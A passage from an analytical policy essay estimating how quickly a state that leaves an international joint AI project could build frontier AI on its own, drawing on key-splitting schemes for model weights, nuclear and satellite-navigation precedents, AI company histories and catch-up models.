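The United States is again the exception, because dividing knowledge among nationalities would do little to slow its breakout. It would have people in every team and would probably keep the developers too.

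### Employment terms

The project would have more influence over staff it hired itself than over staff on loan from their governments. It could offer long contracts and help with permanent residence, so that researchers and their families could stay if their government left. Even generous pay would be affordable. Paying 150 leading researchers $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 7% of the Oxford memo's projected cost for a leading compute cluster in 2028.

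Contracts that bar researchers from joining a rival for a year or two would be less useful. A court in the defector's own country would have little reason to enforce them against researchers its government wanted. *If Anyone Builds It* includes a draft treaty for a global halt under which inspectors could interview researchers who had worked on banned topics and track their jobs and whereabouts. A defector could refuse to cooperate with such monitoring, though the other members could still notice if their own former researchers started moving there.

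The most restrictive option is to stop people from leaving. In the strictest version that *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes, researchers and auditors would live at a secure data center and could neither leave nor send information out. This could keep methods secret for as long as it lasted, but the job would be very unattractive, and a government that wanted its citizens back would have a new reason to quarrel with the project. Forethought hopes that researchers would accept tough security more willingly for an international project than for a purely American one.

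### Splitting the weights

Forethought's plan, in which six of the nine founders must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, depends on the technology. For a stored copy, the technology exists. The project can encrypt the weights with a single key and then split the key, which is far smaller than the model. In a standard method called Shamir's secret sharing, the key k is the first term of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

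f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Six values determine the polynomial and so reveal the key. In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so five values are consistent with every possible key, and five founders together learn nothing about the key.

A lone defector's share is therefore useless, while the other eight founders can still open the weights. If four left, the remaining five would be locked out, as with chip licenses that need six founders. Six could also open the weights without the other three, even if one of the three was the United States.

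Chips need the decrypted weights to run or train a large model at a practical speed, so a host that seized a working data center might copy them from the machines without asking anyone for a share of the key. Special hardware can keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the processor, but like a remote lock, it would have to resist a government that physically holds the chip.

Plan A also limits the total outgoing data from its research data centers to about one megabyte per second. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take 23 days to send out even if the transfer used the whole connection. This should stop most remote thieves, but not a host state, which could carry the disks out of the building.

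The project could instead divide a running model between countries, with one site doing the first part of each calculation and another finishing it. A host that seized one site would get only part of the model. But users would wait longer for answers, because data would have to cross a border for every word the model produced. Either host could also shut the model down. The delay may be worth accepting for the most capable models. Dividing training this way would be much more expensive, because training exchanges far more data.

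### The price of secrecy

Plan A's *AI 2040 transparency plan* tries to quantify how much progress would leak under three arrangements. Under full transparency, the public can see almost all research, but not the model weights. Under filtered transparency, research happens inside a secure site, but people can leave and auditors can publish redacted reports. Under strict secrecy, the people must stay inside the site as well.

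In August 2026, one of Plan A's authors combined the supplement's estimates for algorithms with new ones for weights:

| | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Strict secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

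The totals are based on the assumption that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A thief can obtain the benefit of that compute only by taking the weights. For filtered transparency, the total is half of 47% plus half of 1%, or 24%.

These figures are the authors' judgments, not measurements. The supplement calls them very rough and says that its authors aren't security experts. The figures also describe leaks to a covert project, a secret program outside the agreed research sites. A member of a joint project starts with far more access. Its staff know many of the methods because the project taught them, and its data centers may hold the weights.

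By the same formula, a complete, usable copy of the weights raises a departing member's total share of progress to 84% under full transparency, 74% under filtered transparency and 57% under strict secrecy. Without the weights, even a member that knew every method would have only 50%. These shares don't convert directly into months of breakout time, but on these assumptions, keeping the weights from a defector matters more than keeping any particular method from it.

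Secrecy also makes the project itself harder to check. Planned Obsolescence describes METR's review of several AI companies' risks under confidentiality rules. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss everything the companies had provided, and many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more people. Under strict secrecy, outsiders could never review the project, so its own staff would have to find all of its mistakes. Plan A favors full transparency because it considers bad regulation a greater worry than covert projects.

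Publishing everything also carries a risk for a joint project, because a defector could read about each improvement along with everyone else, and its methods would never fall behind. Plan A would address this by relying more on additional compute and less on new algorithms. If only a quarter of progress came from algorithms and data, the leak under full transparency would fall from 38% to about 24%, the same as under filtered transparency. But the project would then need more data centers, and a defector could seize the ones on its soil.

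## How long leavers and newcomers have taken

No state has yet had to build a frontier model from seized data centers, returning researchers and remembered methods, so nobody has measured how long it takes. The closest evidence comes from states that lost their partners in other large technical projects, and from companies that built frontier AI from scratch. Britain tested an atomic bomb about six years after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with it. China tested one about four years after its Soviet advisers left. Three AI companies, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, reached the frontier one and a half to just over three years after they were founded.

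### Britain after 1946

Britain led atomic research at first but soon lost its lead. In September 1941 it became the first state to decide to build a bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed little interest because they thought their science was better. A year later Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge called its early research "a dwindling asset". The two countries pooled their work in August 1943, largely on American terms.

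The partnership ended soon after the war. The McMahon Act of August 1946 prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies, and Brown notes that it covered civilian information too and carried the death penalty. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. The United States shut Britain out of the project, but Britain ended up in much the same position as a state that leaves, with people who had worked on the inside and no access to what the Americans learned next.

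Britain first tested a bomb on October 3, 1952, six years and two months after the Act and five years and nine months after ministers formally decided to build one, on January 8, 1947. Officials had expected the work to take five years from that decision, nine months less than it did, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), a post by British government historians. Preparations had begun by December 1945, when a cabinet committee authorized a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, according to a chronology from the British Academy.

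Britain already knew most of what it needed to design the bomb. William Penney, who led the design team, had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and the team kept its design as close as it could to the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Britain was also receiving half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, though it later gave up much of that ore in return for some technical information from the Americans.

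It didn't have any plutonium, or a plant to make it. Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, excerpts from the official history, describes how Britain relied on Canada for work on separating plutonium, including a successful pilot plant. The full-scale plants still had to go up in Britain, and they set the pace:

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
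|---|---|---|
| Construction starts at Windscale | September 1947 | |
| First reactor runs | October 1950 | 37 |
| First plutonium metal | March 1952 | 17 |
| Test | October 1952 | 6 |

Building the reactors and extracting their plutonium took 54 of the 69 months between the decision and the test. The first plutonium was too impure for a bomb, and the reactors produced less than planned because of errors in the design calculations. Penney's team got its core in time partly because its improvements to the bomb had cut the plutonium needed by 15%.

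The cutoff slowed this work in small ways. British engineers wanted to cool the reactors with helium, but it came mainly from the United States, which would not supply it for weapons work, so they used air. In 1948, when they were already machining the graphite blocks, a visiting American physicist, Walter Zinn, gave them information that made them change the reactors' layout. How much time his visit saved is unclear, but building the reactors with the wrong layout could have delayed the work much more than a redesign.

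Experience from the joint project clearly helped Britain, but Britain still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had never been a partner. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and three years before Britain. It had information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Brown thinks this explains much of the Soviet success. A stolen design and a government willing to spend whatever was needed apparently helped the Soviet Union more than a team of former insiders on a tight budget helped Britain.

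Britain's breakout time also depends heavily on which capability it is measured against. In 1952 Britain reached the capability the United States had when it shut Britain out, but a month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain decided to build its own in July 1954 and tested one successfully in November 1957, five years after the American test. It had been more than seven years behind on the first atomic bomb, so the gap was narrowing, but Britain had still not caught up when the United States agreed to resume cooperation in 1958.

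### China after 1960

In 1960, China was more like a host that takes over a half-finished site. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, count six agreements under which the Soviet Union helped China with everything from uranium mining to bomb design. The help included extensive training. A former head of China's main nuclear research institute told Shen that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when a team of Soviet specialists arrived in May 1957 and 6,000 two and a half years later.

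China had plenty of warning that Soviet help would end. The Soviet Union had promised a model bomb with blueprints but kept finding reasons not to send them, such as the security of the storeroom China had built for the bomb. In June 1959 it told China that it would delay the delivery by at least two years. Chinese officials then hurried to finish their uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou to learn as much as possible from the Soviet experts before the experts left, according to Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*. Workers installed the first machines on December 27, 1959. By August 23, 1960, every Soviet specialist in China's nuclear industry had gone home.

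At that point China had completed nine of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviets had promised to help build, and had to shut down another nine for lack of equipment and materials. Lanzhou was one of the better-supplied projects. Its main building was up, and most of its machines had arrived, secondhand from the Soviet program. Some important components were still missing, and the departing experts had burned technical documents or taken them away.

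The plant also had no staff who had ever run an enrichment plant. The Soviet Union had refused to take Chinese apprentices at its own, so China built a practice laboratory in Beijing, where Soviet experts trained some of the key staff. According to a Chinese official history translated by JPRS (1988), a US government translation service, there were 595 trained staff, and they had a "preliminary understanding" of the technology. Some of the plant's workers were so pessimistic that they considered going home to farm.

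According to the same history, the engineers next inspected the whole plant and found 1,395 problems. They replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed more than 10,000 leaks, because the uranium gas is corrosive and the machines have to be airtight. Factories in dozens of cities made the missing parts. The Soviet startup plan was too slow for the test date China had chosen, so a team of theorists recalculated it. They found a way to produce weapons-grade uranium with only five of the nine groups of machines running, half a year ahead of the original schedule.

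The Soviet Union had also refused to hand over the technology for making uranium gas, so China had to make the gas itself. Zhang writes that the pilot facility that produced the first 18.5 tons had two simple stoves as its main equipment, each two meters high.

Engineers finished assembling the Lanzhou enrichment plant in November 1962, 27 months after the Soviet experts left. The plant produced its first 90% enriched uranium 14 months later, on January 14, 1964. China tested a bomb nine months after that, on October 16, four years and two months after the Soviet departure. Premier Zhou Enlai had planned on eight years from mid-1959, and some foreign observers had predicted 20.

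China's plutonium program gives some idea of how much time the half-built plant at Lanzhou saved. Work on the country's first plutonium reactor had just begun when relations with Moscow soured, and officials suspended it to concentrate on Lanzhou. The reactor first ran in October 1966, and a pilot plant for extracting the plutonium followed in 1968. China thus had bomb material within three and a half years by the uranium route, for which most of the equipment had arrived, but only after about eight years by the plutonium route, for which it had to build almost everything itself. The comparison exaggerates the time saved by the equipment because the suspension caused part of the plutonium delay, although officials chose Lanzhou because it was much further along.

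Historians differ on how much Soviet help mattered. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements. John Lewis and Xue Litai found that China did most of the work without foreign help, according to a Publishers Weekly review of their book *China Builds the Bomb*, a standard history of the program. Both conclusions seem right, because making a half-equipped plant work was most of the labor, but China would have needed several more years to design and equip one on its own.

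The Soviet Union seems to have achieved very little by withholding the model bomb from China. In its letter of June 1959, it argued that China wouldn't need the bomb data for at least two years, because China had no bomb material yet. China took four and a half years to produce the material, which gave its designers time to work out a bomb. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the decision a blunder, since it came too late to stop the program and left Moscow with no leverage. The other members of a joint AI project could make the same mistake if they withheld something the defector could work out while waiting for something else it needed.

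### The two countries that left Galileo

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, has lost two partners, and only one of them went on to build a system of its own.

China signed up to Galileo in 2003 and joined the body managing its development in October 2004. It committed €200 million, including €70 million for the development phase, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*. China wanted to learn what a modern independent navigation system required. It already had BeiDou, a small system that Dinerman's *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* calls clumsy. The Europeans decided against giving China full membership. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," said a Chinese space official quoted in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*. The body China had joined closed at the end of 2006, and China had no seat on its successor.

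China launched the first satellite of a new BeiDou generation in April 2007, a few months after it left Galileo, so it must have been designing the system while it was still a partner. The new system began serving Asia and the Pacific in December 2012, six years after the exit, and the whole world in July 2020, thirteen and a half years after it. Galileo opened its first services in December 2016, so China had a regional service before its former partners did, but they had a global one first.

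It is hard to tell how much of this China owed to Galileo. China had its own rockets, a working first-generation system and a government that wanted independence from the American GPS, so it would probably have built the new BeiDou anyway. The case mostly shows that a member can run a rival program the whole time it belongs to a joint one. Measuring breakout time from the exit would then miss several years of work.

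Britain's exit from Galileo went very differently. The EU reserves Galileo's encrypted service for its members' governments and armed forces, as the Centre for European Reform's *Moving on after Galileo* explains. Britain wanted full access after leaving the EU, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms. PoliticsHome's *Ministers slam fresh EU move to exclude Britain from Galileo satellite project* reports that the EU voted in 2018 to go ahead with new contracts that excluded British companies, and that the finance minister had already hinted that Britain might build a rival system. Britain formally withdrew late that year.

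On paper, Britain was well placed to do so. Its companies had built important parts of Galileo's satellites, and its overseas territories hosted some of the ground stations. The British government gently reminded the EU of the ground stations in a document during the negotiations, according to Iptegrity's *Galileo*. Britain still didn't get the access it wanted.

The government funded design work on a British satellite navigation system in August 2018 and dropped the plan in September 2020. The system would have cost billions of pounds, and Britain could still use GPS, including its military signals. Because an ally already provided a good enough substitute, the remaining reasons to build a British system were mostly independence and pride. Britain doesn't seem to have dropped the plan for lack of skill. A state leaving an AI project might also decide against building its own models if a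 friendly country would sell it access to strong ones.

### Three AI companies

Anthropic is the best example of people leaving a frontier AI project to start a rival. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research there, and the GPT-3 paper's first author. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's best language model. The founders knew how to train a frontier model but had no data center and, at first, little money. By the spring of 2022 they had raised about $700 million.

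Anthropic had an early version of its model, Claude, by the summer of 2022 and released a version to the public in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. In March 2024, a little over three years after Anthropic was founded, its Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4 on most of the standard tests for which Anthropic published results.

xAI had the opposite starting point. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with plenty of money, and hired a dozen experienced researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Its first model came out that November and was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Its third, Grok 3, was among the best in the world when it appeared in February 2025, just under two years after the founding.

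Grok 3 was the first model xAI trained on Colossus, its first large data center. It came out roughly half a year after the first chips started running. This may be the closest recorded case to a host taking over a finished site, since xAI had a large new cluster and a team ready to use it. But the team had already worked together for more than a year, training two generations of smaller models. A host whose specialists had just come home from several different teams would first have to gain that experience of working together.

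DeepSeek is the closest example of a developer facing a chip cutoff. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded it in July 2023, after the United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export rules. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. V3 came out in December 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025, 18 months after DeepSeek was founded. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on mathematics and programming tests.

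By the usual formula for training compute, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and it was the better model. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, they would cut it to about a seventh over the 21 months between the two releases. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that this rate, which earlier calculations for a defector assumed, is realistic even for a developer outside the leading companies.

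DeepSeek had a head start when it was founded. High-Flyer had been building AI clusters for years and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the export rules took effect. DeepSeek could also read published research and study other companies' models. OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which is a cheap way to copy some of their abilities.

It helps to split each company's time in two, because the frontier was moving while they worked:

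| | To match the best model at its founding | To match the best models of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 18 months (GPT-3) | about 38 months |
| xAI | about 17 months (GPT-4) | about 23 months |
| DeepSeek | at most 17 months (GPT-4) | about 18 months |

The middle column is approximate because Anthropic didn't publish full results for its 2022 model, and a different set of tests could move any of the dates by several months. Still, all three companies needed about a year and a half to match the model that was leading when they started. This column corresponds to a project that pauses when a member leaves.

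Reaching the frontier has been easier than staying there. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI isn't in that group, despite the size of Colossus 2, and neither is DeepSeek. The best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind. Of the three newcomers, only Anthropic is still at the frontier, and its founders had led the work at OpenAI, the previous leader. That fits the view that leading researchers are the scarcest input, though three companies are too few to establish it.

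### Which missing asset took the longest

| | Had at the start | Lacked most | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | Bomb designers, uranium | Reactors, plutonium | 6 years 2 months to a test |
| China, 1960 | Most of an enrichment plant | Some components, uranium gas, a bomb design | 4 years 2 months to a test |
| China, end of 2006 | Rockets, an older navigation system | Modern satellites | 6 years to regional service |
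| Britain, 2018 | Satellite makers | Money, a pressing need | Gave up after about two years |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Leading researchers | Money, chips | About 3 years |
| xAI, 2023 | Money | A team, a data center | Just under 2 years |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | Staff, older chips | The best chips | 1½ years |

Large industrial plant took the longest to replace in both nuclear cases. Britain's designers could have finished years earlier if they had already had plutonium. China was faster with a less experienced team, and the most obvious reason is the half-equipped plant. A host that keeps joint data centers is better off than either country, because the data centers are finished and were running until the day it left. The four and six years in the table are therefore probably too long for a host with enough compute. They are a better guide for a state that leaves with only its people, or for a host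 whose chips are locked.

Among the companies, xAI caught up faster than Anthropic, but it also started two years later, in 2023. By then many more people had worked on large models, researchers had published far more of the methods, and investors were investing heavily in the field. Anthropic would very likely have been faster if it had started in 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence that money matters more than people. The date of an exit may matter as much as what the leaver takes with it, because a leaver needs to bring less when the methods have already spread widely.

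Money and chips weren't enough for Meta, while the DeepSeek team did very well with a few thousand second-rate chips. Chips still matter, since a company that trains one good model cheaply may be unable to afford the next.

### How far these times apply to a defector

Leavers that gave up are easy to overlook, and the table has only one. Canada is another. Like Britain, it was a partner in the wartime atomic project and lost access under the McMahon Act. It had uranium, trained scientists and a reactor that made plutonium, so in some ways it was better placed than Britain, but it chose not to build a bomb. A count based only on tests would include Britain, which took six years, and miss Canada, which never tried.

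The times for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek describe newcomers that succeeded, and a typical newcomer would take longer or fail. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion and built a model that came close to GPT-4, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff. The German company Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest models that same year. The remaining members of a joint project still have to plan for a defector that succeeds, so the faster cases are the right ones for them to worry about, even though those cases are not typical.

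Urgency greatly affects how long a state takes. The United States took just under three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to its first test, in wartime and with almost unlimited money. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima. Britain took more than six after the McMahon Act, at a time when it relied on American and Canadian loans and factories were closing for lack of coal. The three countries started with different knowledge, so urgency can't explain the whole difference. But a government that broke a treaty to build AI, and expected to face a rival or a military response, would probably behave more like the United States in 1942 than Britain in 1947.

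Outsiders have also tended to overestimate how long a country would take to build a bomb. Foreign predictions of 20 years for China were almost five times too long. The British didn't expect a Soviet bomb until 1954, and it came in 1949. British officials were nearly right about their own country's timeline because they could see its plans. This is a problem for a joint AI project, because its members would be estimating the breakout time of a state that had just stopped giving them any information.

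The bomb was also a fixed target. A 1945 design still worked in 1952, and Britain and China knew a bomb could be built because others had built one. A defector trying to match the capability the project had when the defector left would be in a similar position, because it would know that the model was possible and roughly how it was made. The nuclear cases are much weaker evidence about a defector chasing a project that keeps advancing. The companies are better evidence for that situation, and their record suggests that keeping up is possible while methods spread freely. All three companies could hire people from the leaders and read their papers. A joint project that kept its later methods secret would leave a defector with fewer of these advantages, although the defector would start with more inside knowledge than xAI or DeepSeek had.

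The most important difference is probably the chip supply. Anthropic and xAI could buy or rent as many of the best chips as they could pay for. Even DeepSeek, under export controls, had thousands of them legally. Forethought's draft treaty would cut a defector off from new frontier chips altogether, which is closer to what happened to China in 1960. But China's factories could learn to make valves and seals within a couple of years, whereas no country has learned to make leading AI chips that quickly. A defector could still use what it had seized, but it couldn't expand as xAI did when it doubled the number of chips in Colossus about three months after finishing it.

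## Estimating the interval

No government has left a joint AI project, so any estimate of breakout time must come from a model. A schedule model adds up the time needed for each step between exit and a finished AI system. It suits a defector that only wants the capability the project had on exit day. A catch-up model tracks the gap between the defector's program and the project month by month, so it can also show what happens if the project keeps improving or its methods leak.

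### Adding up the steps

Before it can train anything, a defector needs working chips, a team and the project's methods. It can prepare all three at once, so it has to wait only for the slowest. After the training run comes finishing, in which the team teaches the model to follow instructions and tests it. In months:

Breakout time = max(C, S, M) + R + F

C, S and M are the work left on compute, staff and methods on the day of exit. R is the training run, and F is the finishing work. Preparation before exit reduces C, S or M.

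Suppose a member needs four months to get its seized data centers running, six to assemble its staff and three to reconstruct the methods, working on all three at once. Its training run then takes seven months and finishing takes three, so its breakout time is 16 months. If it starts assembling staff four months before it leaves, it saves only two months, because the data centers then take the longest. Reconstructing the methods early saves nothing. The remaining members can hold up the whole program by delaying any one of the three for long enough.

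Judging by xAI's Grok 3, a team that is ready to start needs about six months to train and finish a model if its data center is big enough for the run. With fewer chips, the run takes proportionally longer. Staff are the hardest input to estimate, because there is no good record of how long specialists recalled from an international project take to become a working team.

### Catching a project that stops

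Gan models a follower that improves in two ways. Its own research covers a fixed distance each month, a. It also picks up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap G shrinks at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

which has the solution

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting G to zero gives the catch-up time:

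T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. A follower with a high u gets most of its speed from the leader.

To use the formula, Gan starts from a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. A six-month lead means that the follower, at its speed before the halt, would cover the gap in six months, so G₀ / (a + δG₀) = 6. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an equation in u alone:

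(1 + u)·ln(1 + u) / u = 12 / 6 = 2

The solution is u ≈ 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. The monthly share δ is then ln(4.9) / 12, or about 13%.

Suppose the gap is 100 units. In the first month the follower closes it at about 17 units a month, 13 from diffusion and a little over three from its own research. After six months it has covered 69 units, and diffusion adds only about four units a month because there is less left to copy. The last 31 units take another six months.

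If the project could end diffusion on the day it stopped, the follower would have only its own research and, at 3.4 units a month, would need about 29 months instead of 12. Gan doesn't give the 29-month figure, but it follows from the formula as the lead multiplied by 1 + u.

The result depends heavily on the size of the lead, which the AI Futures Project puts anywhere between four and eight months:

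| Lead when the project stops | Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 12 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 12 months | 29 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 12 months | 19 months |

So perfect secrecy could add anywhere from seven months to four and a half years, even if everyone agrees on the figure of twelve.

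Imperfect secrecy delays the follower much less than complete secrecy does. Halving diffusion in the six-month example adds only about four months, and ending the other half adds another 13. In Gan's fuller version, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, halving diffusion raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

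### Catching a project that keeps going

As a defector closes the gap, it has less to copy. When it draws level, diffusion is zero and it advances only at the speed of its own research, a. If the project's speed, v, is at least a, the defector can never pass it. The gap settles toward (v − a) / δ, which is zero or more in that case.

The follower in the six-month example does research at about a fifth of the project's original pace. The project could therefore slow down by almost 80% and stay ahead indefinitely. In Gan's fuller version, it could stay ahead with less than 1% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The share is so small partly because Gan assumes that speed grows with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed.

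Slowing down still reduces how long the project could later stop safely. If the project drops to half its original pace, the gap shrinks from 100 units toward 37, and the safe stopping time falls from twelve months to just under seven. If the project moves only as fast as the defector's own research, its lead shrinks toward zero, and so does the time it could safely stop.

### Why a member is harder to hold back than an outsider

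Gan's follower is an outsider that depends on the leader's methods. A departing member has already learned many of them and has trained staff and perhaps a data center, so more of its progress comes from its own research. Take the earlier example of a member six months behind that progresses at half the project's pace without any further help:

| | Outsider in Gan's example | Member without the weights |
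|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 6 months | 6 months |
| Own research, as a share of the project's pace | 20% | 50% |
| Time to catch a project that stops | 12 months | 12 months |
| The same, if the project ends all diffusion | 29 months | 12 months |
| Slowest pace at which the project stays ahead | 20% of full speed | 50% of full speed |

The outsider and the member both need twelve months to catch up with a project that stops. Secrecy after the exit more than doubles the outsider's time but does not change the member's, because this member had already stopped learning from the project. The project also has to keep moving more than twice as fast to stay ahead of the member as it does to stay ahead of the outsider.

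If the member keeps a usable copy of the weights, its catch-up time is zero. Gan therefore measures how long a rival that starts level needs to build a decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress. Both sides begin a pause with equal models and compute, and one later starts cheating.

The timing of the cheating matters because both sides keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. With square-root returns, research capacity then doubles every twelve. If a decisive lead is twelve months of progress and the cheating begins d months into the pause, the time to a decisive lead is

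τ = 12 · log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

This gives a breakout time of 12 months at the start of the pause, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. The models haven't improved in those two years, but the cheater begins with four times the research capacity.

| | Cheating starts with the pause | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rival, to a decisive lead of 6 months | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Equal rival, to a decisive lead of 12 months | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
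| Equal rival, to a decisive lead of 18 months | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| Follower 6 months behind that relies on diffusion, to draw level | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Follower 6 months behind with equal compute and no diffusion, to draw level | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The figures for equals fit a large host well. Gan's full-speed program uses half its compute for research and most of the rest to serve customers. A host that leaves with half the project's compute and stops serving customers can put as many chips into research as that program does.

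The formula assumes that the cheater keeps adding chips after it breaks out. If a chip cutoff instead fixes its compute from that day, the three times for a twelve-month lead become about 17, 8.7 and 4.3 months. The cutoff adds five months if the breakout happens at the start of the pause, but less than two weeks if it happens two years in, because by then the cheater already has enough chips to finish quickly.

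All of these inputs are assumptions, including the growth of compute and the square-root returns. Gan describes them as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do. Nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to count as decisive. Gan also assumes 18 months between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists, but doubling that gap only raises the follower's catch-up time after two years of pause from 5.7 months to 5.8.

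### Chips that pile up during a pause

Forethought calls the same problem "dry tinder" in its critique of Plan A. Under the plan, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI self-improvement about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, self-improvement would run about 25 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would run about 600 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

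Gan's square-root rule is less extreme. It turns a ten-thousandfold increase in compute into a hundredfold increase in speed, so the same year would shrink to just under four days. A government trying to respond may find four days hardly more useful than one.

Growth on this scale would also weaken the protection that comes from giving each member a small share. If a joint project's compute grew a hundredfold, a host that still held 6.25% of it would have more than six times as many chips as the whole project had at the start. It could repeat the project's original training run six times faster than the project did.

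Methods can accumulate in the same way. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a defector could start using every banned method almost immediately. A joint project that studied powerful methods but did not use them would have the same problem with any member whose staff had read the results.

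Forethought's speed-ups assume that AI can improve itself mainly through better software. If a shortage of chips for experiments would normally prevent that, runaway self-improvement might never start at today's level of compute. The extra data centers would then create another risk by removing the shortage.

### AI that does AI research

The schedule and catch-up models both assume the defector's staff are human, but AI agents now do some of the same work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

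OpenAI's agents still perform unevenly. They complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Agents could take over much of the routine monitoring of long training runs, which would help a small host because its scarcest people are those who can keep such a run from going wrong. Agents would help less with rewriting the software that runs models across a seized data center. The host would still need capable people in charge. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and its researchers still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

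In the catch-up model's six-month example, using agents to double the speed of the outsider's own research would cut its catch-up time from twelve months to about eight, or from 29 months to about 15 without diffusion. Automation would therefore cancel most of the delay the project gained by keeping its methods secret. Automation would also speed up the project if it kept going, so the defector gains most when the project has paused.

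There are two reasons for caution about assuming such a doubling. First, agents run on chips, and OpenAI names compute as a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. A small host would have to choose between running agents and training its model. Second, benchmarks may exaggerate what agents can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that benchmarks suggest AI can complete at 80% success with the length companies measured internally. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

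### Models that anyone can download

A defector that leaves without the project's weights can start from a model whose weights are public. The best of these models are only months behind the frontier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models on a common index of benchmark scores. For each open model, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, in which case the true lag is longer.

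Other measures mostly give longer lags. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the lag on private tests is probably closer to the real one.

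A range of three to ten months seems fair. Under Gan's assumptions, a small host that put all of its 6.25% into research would have an eighth as many research chips as the full-speed program and, with square-root returns, about 35% of its speed. With no new chips and no diffusion, the host would need about eight months to close a three-month gap and 21 to close a ten-month one.

Open models might not stay this close to a joint project. If the training limit in Forethought's draft treaty held worldwide, the best open model would stop improving while the project moved on. Raschka counts Kimi's lag from the release of the same closed model, so it grew from 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4 to 93 days 29 days later. After two years without a new open model, the gap would be more than two years, unless the project had paused. Open weights therefore shorten breakout time most in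 a project's early years.

### Estimates for the three cases

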